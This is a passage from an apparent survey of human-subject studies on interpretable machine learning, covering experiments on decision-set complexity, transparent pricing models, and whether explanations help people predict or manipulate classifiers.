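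However, the evidence for harm is thin, since it comes from one type of position and two groups of 29 people. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, showed no significant effect and was too small to confirm the harm, with only seven aided and two unaided participants left in the analysis. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are preliminary and their domain narrow. Still, their result is a good candidate for a counterexample to the assumption that a correct explanation can do no harm, and one reliable counterexample would be enough to refute it.

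### Who writes the explanation

In these studies, people had to turn the learned programs into readable text or create templates for doing so. The same was true of a 2023 study in which a series of explanations helped participants rediscover merge sort, a method for sorting a list. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

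The task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If any of eight parts could be at fault, a test that separates them four and four is best, because either result rules out half of them. A test that separates one from seven usually rules out only one. An inductive logic programming system learned this strategy as logic programs, several language models translated the programs into English, and separate runs of language models scored the explanations. Researchers then checked the highest-scoring explanations by hand and found that some made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

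The analysis covered 144 people recruited online, of whom 40 received no explanation, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. After training on circuits, participants chose tests in three tasks that reward the same strategy: new circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any task (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). By Michie's criterion the system was strong but not ultra-strong, even though the language models had rated its explanations above the hand-made templates that had worked in earlier studies.

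Ai and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those given expert-written explanations did better on circuits than both other groups, by about one standard deviation. This would fit the idea of a cognitive window, since the experts had kept to the central decision rule while the language models had written at greater length. But the evidence is weak, because the planned analysis had found nothing, the later comparisons divided people by first score, reading time and question difficulty, and most of the resulting p-values were only just below 0.05. Ai and colleagues report no benefit from either kind of explanation for the 88 people who had started badly and presumably needed the most help.

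## Shorter rules and smaller models

Shortening an explanation is easy to automate. For example, a decision set is a collection of if-then rules that people can read in any order. An algorithm that learns one from data can subtract points from its score for every rule it adds, a penalty called a regularizer. With a mild penalty, the algorithm keeps every rule that noticeably improves its predictions, but with a severe one it may keep only two or three rules and predict badly. Researchers often present having fewer rules as a gain in comprehensibility.

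There is some reason to expect shorter explanations to be better. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for models that process language, people need explanations to be selective, so an explanation that suits people can't reflect the model perfectly. Making an explanation shorter therefore means either using a model that predicts less well or leaving more out of the explanation. Shorter explanations may not always be easier to understand, since the Osnabrück students did best on one of the longest programs, but their programs also described different relations. Testing the effect of size requires changing it while holding other things constant.

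### Feeding and treating aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, wanted to know which kinds of complexity a regularizer should penalise. Their team, which included Doshi-Velez and Kim, wrote decision sets by hand to resemble the ones that algorithms learn. A longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), contains this example:

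```
calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains
rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables
```

In these rules, "and" takes priority over "or". The first rule applies if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny. The alien then wants either spices or both vegetables and grains.

Participants read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned what each one liked to eat in various settings. In a clinical version, the system had learned which drugs would treat each alien's symptoms. The rules had the same logical structure in both versions, but the stakes were meant to feel higher in the clinical one, since a wrong drug could be fatal. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods were grains, which drugs were antibiotics, and so on. The invented antibiotics all had names starting with A (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin) to make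 them about as easy to classify as foods.

Each participant did three tasks. This example question uses the rules above and the format Lage and colleagues describe, but it is not one of theirs. Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy, and the weather is sunny.

- **Simulation:** What could the alien eat? The first rule applies, so the answer is spices, or vegetables and grains.
- **Verification:** The system recommends cinnamon and rice. Will the alien be satisfied? Yes, because cinnamon is a spice.
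- **Counterfactual:** If "sunny" changed to "rainy", would the alien's satisfaction with this meal change? Yes, because the second rule would apply instead, and the meal contains neither dairy nor vegetables.

The team ran three experiments, each in both the recipe and the clinical version:

- The length experiment used sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome.
- The concept experiment introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. Some rule sets defined each concept on a line of its own and then referred to it by name. Others wrote out the combination every time. In an earlier study by the same group, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gave the name "windy" to the combination "checking the news or coughing".
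- The repetition experiment varied how often the alien's conditions appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times.

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers for each of the six experiments. Everyone got three practice questions, and a second set of three if they made a mistake. The researchers excluded people who failed both sets and six who spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900 participants. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. After each question, participants rated its difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

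This is a pure example of human-grounded evaluation. The participants were members of the public, and the task reduced using a real system to reading and applying its rules. Nobody knows what an alien likes to eat, so participants could not rely on their own knowledge or object that a rule was wrong. The rules did not come from a trained model, so they could not be unfaithful to one. If people were slower with one rule set than another, the cause had to be the rules themselves.

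A doctor might notice that a rule recommends a dangerous drug, but someone treating an alien has no prior knowledge of which drugs are dangerous. The experiments therefore cannot show whether shorter rules help people recognise bad ones.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of a concept

The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

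| Change to the rule set | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2* | 1.0 |
| One more term in each outcome | 2.4* | 1.6 |
| One more concept | 6.0* | 5.9* |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0* | −7.9* |
| One more repetition of the alien's conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The paper's text reports the significant effects of length in the recipe domain, but its results table shows them in the clinical domain, and this report follows the table. The discrepancy matters little because the estimates are similar in both domains.

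Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. At these rates, one new concept added as much time as five or six new rules. Shortening a rule set by defining new concepts could therefore easily make it slower to use.

However, the comparison between rules and concepts is somewhat uneven, because people had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip any rule that did not mention the alien's conditions. In the length experiment, each condition appeared three times however many rules there were, so a longer set gave people more to scan but no more places to check. In Lipton's terms, the added rules mostly increased the total size of the model, while the added concepts increased the length of the computation. On this reading, the result agrees with the finding of Piltaver and colleagues that the depth of the path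 people had to follow mattered most in classification trees.

The effect of naming concepts surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected names to save time, as the theory of cognitive chunks suggests. In an example they borrow from the psychologist George Miller, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This works because people already know the three agencies. People don't already think of checking the news or coughing as a single thing called "windy", so a reader has to find the definition, apply it, and then return to the rule. Each name also appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to make up for the effort of learning it. The invented predicate in the family-tree experiment stood for "parent", a concept that everyone has, yet it made no general difference.

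Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. They propose testing whether the effect persists when the concepts are more familiar or occur more often. Until someone does, the result is evidence only against arbitrary new names.

Repeated terms had no significant effect on response time. This casts doubt on one reason researchers had earlier trained decision sets to avoid overlap between rules, which was to make them easier to understand. If the aim is to save readers' time, it would be better to penalize length or new concepts.

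None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so people took longer on harder rule sets instead of making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly. A loan officer rushing through files might well make more mistakes with a complicated rule set. The study also excluded everyone who struggled with this kind of logic on the practice questions, which was more than half the sample. The results therefore don't show that an ordinary reader in a hurry would be as accurate with ten rules as with two.

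Ratings of difficulty mostly followed response times. Each new concept raised the rating by about 0.2 points and each new rule by 0.05. Lage and colleagues see the match between ratings and times as a sign that researchers could sometimes just ask people how hard an explanation is to use. But they caution that the Mechanical Turk workers received a fixed $3, so they earned less per minute on questions that took longer, and this may have partly affected their ratings.

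The task strongly affected both response time and accuracy. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions across the experiments. In the length experiments, the odds of answering them correctly were about 76% lower in the clinical version and 82% lower in the recipe version. Verification also took longer than simulation. Participants probably simulated the rules first and then did something further with the result. Yet the kinds of complexity ranked in the same order for every task, with concepts first, then length, then repetition. Of 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain, none clearly reversed in the other. This supports the team's hope that general design principles exist, at least for decision sets and readers comfortable with logic.

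### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden model

Because people have opinions about what a home is worth, an experiment on house prices can test whether they spot a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

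The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York City. Participants saw eight features of each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The simpler model used only two of these:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these three numbers and added weights for the remaining six features. Both models accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. The displayed predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the apartments. Participants therefore got practically the same advice from either model, but the models looked different. Four groups saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

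In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, seeing the actual price of each. For each of twelve other apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the selling price themselves. The experiment separately measured how well people could simulate the model, how closely they followed it, and how far they corrected it when it was badly wrong.

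People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors in guessing its predictions, as expected (p < 0.001), since most people can do the arithmetic in their heads. With one bathroom and 800 square feet, for example, the predicted price is $350,000 plus $800,000 minus $260,000, or $890,000.

People who saw the eight-feature model's weights made larger errors than any of the other three groups, including those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in an unplanned analysis, but it held in the second experiment too. A model with eight weights is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone with a calculator could do the sum in a minute or two, but people apparently didn't do it. Those without the weights had to judge from the examples they had seen, which worked better than having a long formula.

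On the ten ordinary apartments, people would have done best to copy the model's prediction, because it was more accurate than they were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team expected people to trust a simple, visible model more and so follow its predictions more closely, but found no significant difference in how closely people followed the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.5). People did report slightly more confidence in the visible model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

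Distance from the model's prediction is an imperfect measure of trust, since someone might have come up with a similar price without the model. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, therefore used a standard measure from research on advice:

weight of advice = |u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>| / |m − u<sub>1</sub>|

Here u<sub>1</sub> is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u<sub>2</sub> is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.205). Whether the hidden model's advice was labeled "Model" or "Human Expert" did not matter either.

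All the groups with a model were, on average, more accurate on ordinary apartments than the group without one. But they were less accurate than the model itself, so their adjustments to its predictions reduced accuracy overall.

**Correcting the model.** The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 although the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is probably more than a sensible buyer would pay for them.

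For the invented apartment, people with either visible model stayed closer to the excessive prediction than people with a hidden model (p = 0.003), so they corrected the mistake less. The result was the same (p < 0.001) when the second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The invented apartment has no true price, so the prediction is called a mistake partly because people without a model gave lower estimates. For the real apartment, people with a visible model made larger errors about the price in both experiments, but did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

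### Why the visible model's mistakes were harder to correct

In the third experiment, however, the visible models did no harm. People had estimated the price of every apartment before they learned there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference.

One possible explanation is information overload. People who have several numbers to take in may look at the formula instead of the apartment, and so miss that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at the apartment by itself.

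The other is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen or written down pulls their later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature formula simulated it well, so their guesses were close to $1.5 million. Those with a hidden model apparently assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, and guessed too low. Their wrong guess then anchored them on a more reasonable price.

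If this is right, people were worse at correcting the model partly because they could simulate it well. A researcher who tested only simulation would have rated the visible two-feature model the best of the four and missed that it also made people worse at catching a serious mistake.

The fourth experiment distinguished between the conjectures by removing the simulation step, so participants had no guess of their own on the screen. Its 800 participants saw only two-feature models. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of them saw a warning in red that asked them to take this into account. The table compares the results for the invented 726-square-foot apartment across all four experiments.

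| Experiment | What people did before their final estimate | Less correction with a visible model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the model's prediction | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | Guessed the model's prediction | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | Made their own estimate before hearing of the model | No (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | Saw the model's prediction and rated their confidence in it | Yes (p < 0.001) |
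| 4, warning | The same, with a warning about the layout | No (p = 0.996) |

The fourth experiment found the same pattern for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. So the harm appeared even when people had no simulated price to anchor on, and it disappeared when a message drew their attention to the layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues consider this consistent with information overload.

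The overload explanation is consistent, but "overload" seems a strong word for a formula with three numbers. If the amount of information were the problem, the eight-feature formula should have hurt people's ability to correct mistakes much more than the two-feature one. The team saw no strong effect of the number of features on that ability, so they dropped the eight-feature models from the last experiment.

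Another possible explanation is that the formula gave people a reason to accept the price. Someone who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 has an explanation for the $1.5 million price, and may not ask whether that explanation makes sense for this apartment. Before the first experiment, the team had noted that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its predictions. A warning about the layout would help in either case, because it tells people that something is unusual and where to look. So the experiments establish fairly well that seeing how a model works can make it harder for people to correct its mistakes, and that drawing attention to the unusual case removes the problem, but they don't establish that overload is the cause.

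The design may also have favoured correction. In the 2021 version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare the situation of people with the two-feature model to the "broken leg problem" in research on decisions. A model may predict well how often someone goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. People with the two-feature model knew the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use, so they had a good reason to overrule it, but they often didn't correct its predictions by enough. The team also point out that people can correct a prediction without knowing why it is wrong, since they can just feel that the price is too high.

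Seeing the formula did help the researchers find the mistake. They invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model put too much value on bathrooms. They say such a case would have been harder to find in a hidden model. But they were studying the formula to find where it would fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. This may explain the apparent conflict with the common belief that transparency exposes errors. Transparency can help an analyst who has time to look for errors and still distract someone who uses the model every day.

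Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a system could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the weights until users request them. The third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two ideas. All of this evidence comes from laypeople pricing apartments with linear models, and the team expects that results might differ with professionals or other kinds of model.

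### What a count of rules or features can stand for

Size is a reasonable proxy for how much work it takes to read an explanation carefully. People took longer with more rules, and two visible weights were easier to use than eight. But the work per item varies so much that a total is hard to interpret unless the items are of the same kind. A set of four rules with five new concepts would probably take longer to apply than a set of ten plain rules.

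Earlier work had suggested that no single count is an adequate proxy for interpretability. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, by Lage and other researchers, presented an algorithm that chose between models by running studies with people instead of using a fixed proxy such as sparsity. The results tended to favour different proxies on different datasets. The alien experiments did find a consistent ranking, but consistency was easier to achieve there because they used one kind of model and invented domains with the same logical structure.

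Size is a much worse proxy for how well an explanation helps people make decisions. The two-feature model was the easiest to simulate, but people used its advice no better than that of a hidden eight-feature model, and they were worse at correcting it than people who saw no weights. Shortening the formula could not fix this, because it was already about as short as a useful pricing formula can be.

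Neither set of experiments tested what happens when a short explanation leaves things out. A two-rule decision set told participants everything about that alien's tastes, and the two-feature formula was the complete model. But a short explanation of a large neural network leaves out most of what the network does. Lage and colleagues cite some evidence that such omissions hurt people's understanding. In a 2013 study of a recommendation system, Todd Kulesza and others varied how much of the system an explanation covered, and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of it. Lage and colleagues also cite two studies that found larger models more interpretable in some cases.

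More recent work has focused more on the content of explanations than on their length. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much explanations improve predictions of language models' answers to questions about a supplied text. The explanations listed the parts of the text that had most influenced the model. Listing three parts instead of one did not increase the average gain, although it remained positive. Whole sentences were more useful than isolated words. One to three is a narrow range, but the result is consistent with the alien experiments' finding that the kind of unit in an explanation can matter more than the number of units.

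*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about another proxy, correctness. Participants saw heatmaps marking the parts of a time series, such as a sensor reading, that had supposedly mattered to a model, and had to predict how the model would classify the series. The researchers deliberately made some heatmaps less correct. A moderate loss of correctness made people's predictions worse, but further losses changed little, and even fully correct heatmaps did not guarantee accurate predictions. So a correctness score computed without people needs to be checked against human performance, just as a count of rules does. Because every participant saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether people would have predicted the model less accurately with no explanation.

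## Predicting a classifier's answers with and without explanations

A large neural network isn't simulatable in Lipton's original sense, but a person may still be able to predict what it will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability in this later sense by measuring whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. Other researchers had run similar tests, but Hase and Bansal argued that none had separated the effect of the explanations from everything else that can lead to a right answer.

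The study used two neural networks as classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The other used a table of facts about a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80% of the time.

Each participant got one of five kinds of explanation. The examples below all concern the same review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network classified as positive.

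- **LIME** makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's outputs for them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Participants saw the five most important features with their weights. For this review, all five weights were tiny.
- **Anchor** looks for an if-then rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. Here the rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" is positive.
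- **Decision Boundary** looks for a few edits that flip the output, and shows the steps. Here it changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique".
- **Prototype** is a network of its own, which classifies an input by finding the most similar of its stored examples. It measures similarity as e<sup>−d²</sup>, where d is the distance between the two inside the network. Participants saw the stored example and any features that mattered for the match. Here they saw a review praising a first-time director, with no important words marked.
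- **Composite** combines the other four.

### A test before and a test after

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

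The simulation gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2. Someone who got 20 of 32 right in phase 2 and 23 in phase 4 would have a gain of about nine percentage points. Researchers still use this design. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models' explanations of their own answers.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output. A program made the edits. In the reviews, it swapped words for related ones, which often gave odd results. The review above became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the network's output changed to negative.

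After seeing explanations, participants got this item right only 7 times out of 13, and no method improved on the first round. This is unsurprising, since Anchor's rule didn't cover reviews without the word "bittersweet", and LIME's weights were too small to suggest that these edits would matter. LIME was more useful for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network judged positive. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", and both words remained after the edits, so the output was likely to stay positive, and it did. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

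Hase and Bansal change the input and ask people to predict the output, because yes-or-no answers are easier to collect and score than people's own edits. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual task, people have to find the change themselves. Later studies showed that the two versions can give different results.

### Right answers without understanding

Hase and Bansal built four safeguards into their design, each against a different way of scoring well without learning anything about the model.

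The forward and counterfactual tests used different inputs from the ones explained. In the forward test, the explanations covered only the 16 study examples, and in the counterfactual test they covered only the unedited input. In three earlier studies, people predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs that the explanations described. LIME displays the network's predicted probability, so a participant could read off the answer, a problem researchers call leakage.

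**Balancing the model's right and wrong outputs.** Suppose a network judges 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A participant who knows nothing about the network judges 80 correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the network's. If she uses her own judgments as predictions of the network's, her accuracy is 74%, because they agree on 72 reviews that both get right and 2 that both get wrong. If an explanation that highlights opinion words then helps her judge 95 reviews correctly, her agreement with the network rises to 86%. This 12-point gain comes only from her judging reviews better, though it could be mistaken for a better understanding of the network.

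The false gain is the difference between her scores before and after the explanation, so comparing those scores doesn't remove it. Balancing the network's correct and incorrect outputs does. If the network is right on 50 of the 100 reviews and wrong on the other 50, she scores 50% both times. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in each category, and made sure participants knew this. They also chose the edits in the counterfactual test so that half changed the model's output. However, the balanced sample is unlike ordinary use, in which someone can predict an accurate model's output fairly well just by working out the right answer.

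Studies should require a prediction for every input, because letting people skip inputs makes narrow explanations look better than they are. For example, an Anchor rule might apply to 10 reviews in 100 and give the right prediction for 9 of them. Someone who answered only those 10 would score 90% without knowing how the model classifies the rest.

People's accuracy with explanations should be compared with their accuracy without them. In this study, people already averaged 71% on the income data before they saw any explanations, so a score of 70% with explanations would not show that the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal knew of no earlier evaluation that had measured people's accuracy after they saw the same examples without explanations.

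Some studies don't follow these rules. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified beer reviews and news articles themselves, then predicted a model's output for each text while looking at an explanation of that output. The researchers had picked texts on which the models were right 80–90% of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanations and gave the correct category every time would have scored 80–90%.

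### Two gains out of twenty

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation. Hase and Bansal excluded two people who did badly on a screening test and one who finished extremely quickly, which left 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

The table shows the simulation gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results divide the answers by type of data, and the last two divide the same answers by type of test. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

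| | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8* | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
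| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on the income data and Prototype in the counterfactual test showed clear gains. One plausible reason for LIME's success is that every income record has the same features, so what people learn about the weight of education in one record applies to the next, whereas the words in one review may never appear in another. Prototype helped only when people had the explanation next to the input, which suggests that they couldn't apply much of what they learned to new cases. Some participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned in the study phase.

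Even these two gains are uncertain. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the twenty comparisons would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Two did, at 0.014 and 0.032, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. People in the Prototype condition were also presumably predicting a different network's answers than everyone else was, since Prototype is its own model.

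The failures to find a gain are no more conclusive. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of data and explanation, or about four tests per combination. An interval of ±10 points is compatible with a useful gain of 8 points and with a loss of the same size. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* calculated that 50 people per group were needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points between groups. Testing the same people twice needs fewer participants, but probably not so few. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because of the wide intervals.

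The participant pool was also narrow. Hase and Bansal wanted people with some quantitative training because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. The results therefore don't show what a typical loan applicant or loan officer would learn from such explanations.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that the same people always took the test first without explanations and then with them. Practice alone could have improved their scores, especially since they saw the same examples and questions twice. This is a fair objection to the two positive results, but it makes the other results look worse for the explanations, because practice should have raised those scores too and they barely changed.

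### Explanations that people like

Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings for both types of data. For the income data, Composite averaged 5.1, but its gain was close to zero. Prototype had the lowest average for that data, 4.2, although it helped most in counterfactual tests.

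Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to get that item right in the counterfactual test. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. They therefore found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, but they add that there may still be a link. At the upper end of the range, each extra rating point would mean about five points of accuracy, which would make ratings quite informative.

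Later studies strengthen the evidence for this mismatch. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reused the forward test with programs that try to detect whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The test documents were chosen to have explanations similar to those of the study documents, so that people could more easily apply what they had learned. Participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but it made them worse at predicting the detectors. SHAP, which also assigns weights to words, gave the best results. LIME and SHAP explanations look much the same on screen, so participants could hardly tell from their appearance which weights to believe.

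In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people who saw fully correct heatmaps and rated them higher also predicted the classifier's answers somewhat better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). With less correct heatmaps, the correlations mostly fell to around zero, so ratings were mostly a poor guide to how well people could predict the classifier when the explanations were flawed. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although the group's average accuracy was 52.5% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

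### Changing an answer instead of predicting it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 people a task closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the counterfactual task. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people do only slightly better than chance. Participants guessed the model's output for a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in that output without changing what the reviewer said about the stay. They could see how the model responded as they edited. The researchers showed one test review, without explanations, after every two training reviews so that participants had less to remember.

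The table shows results for one of the two models, a neural network called BERT. The last two rows use a weighted sum of words that the researchers trained to copy BERT's outputs.

| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Confidence removed by editing test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients (highlights based on the network's sensitivity to each word) | 56.6% | 10.4 |
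| Word weights from the simple copy | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| The same, plus a list of 40 telling words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. But people who saw the list of telling words were better at manipulating the model, by 14.3 points after adjusting for differences between groups of participants (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). They flipped its output in 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people who saw no explanations.

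The two results are consistent. To predict an output, people have to know how everything in the review adds up, but to push it in one direction they need to know only a few words that count heavily. A prediction test alone would have made the word list look useless, even though the list could help someone get fake reviews past the model.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also asked people to change the input, this time with tabular data. Their 340 participants used a decision tree, a set of weights or a mixture of both to learn how a network classified wines or mushrooms. They then had to alter one attribute so that the network changed its answer. For wines, people with weights succeeded 44% of the time and people with trees 27%. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. All these scores are lower than those in the forward test, but that doesn't prove that the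 task is harder, because guessing would score 50% in the forward test but not in this one.

The poor result for trees may be due to the explanation as much as to its readers. The trees only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of the cases shown. If a tree puts the dividing line at 11% alcohol, a reader who moves a wine from 10.8% to 11.1% has applied the tree correctly, but the network's answer won't change if its own line is at 11.5%. People with trees did make smaller changes than the others. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity on ordinary cases and still mislead people about what would change the output.

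In the forward test, people with trees did better when they could see the tree than when they had to remember it (79% against 64% for mushrooms, and 75% against 64% for wines). For people with weights, the difference was not significant. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to remember. But everyone had already studied an explanation, so the test doesn't measure how much either kind of explanation helps compared with none.

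### Have the weak effects held?

Later studies with more people or different data had mostly similar results to the earlier ones, and many again found that explanations improved people's predictions of a classifier's answers only slightly or not at all. The main exceptions were when the explanation revealed something simple about the model that people wouldn't have guessed.

The study by Colin and colleagues is the largest, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, which removes the practice effect. They saw the model's outputs but never the true answers. In each of three rounds, they studied five images and then predicted the model's output for seven new ones, without explanations but with the studied images available for reference. One group got saliency maps unrelated to the model, to check whether any extra picture made people pay more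 attention. This group did no better overall than the group without maps.

In the first task, the network classified images as huskies or wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People without explanations predicted its outputs with 62% accuracy, averaged over the three rounds, and people with the best type of saliency map reached 82%. In the second task, which used two hard-to-distinguish families of leaves, a good saliency map raised the average from 75% to 85%. Both gains are larger than almost all of those in Hase and Bansal's table. But in the third task, where the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, people averaged about 60% without explanations and no map improved on that.

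A standard faithfulness score, which measures how much the network's output drops when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which maps helped. Colin and colleagues suspect the problem is with saliency maps in general, because a map shows which regions affected the output but not what about them mattered. This is clear enough when the map highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the shape, the colour or the size mattered. As evidence, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. They had only three tasks to compare, so their explanation is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

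The heatmaps in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had the same limitation, since they marked the part of the curve that decided the answer but not whether a peak or a valley there meant Class A. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. The others may have found the rule hard to put into words, or may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing.

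Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to measure the most a saliency map could help. Their participants had experience with machine learning and had to predict whether a network that detects trains and buses would change its answer after part of an image was blurred. Some saw an artificial map whose highlighting was designed to give away the answer. These participants got 68% right, compared with 57% for those without maps, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The reported percentages suggest only about six people per group, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

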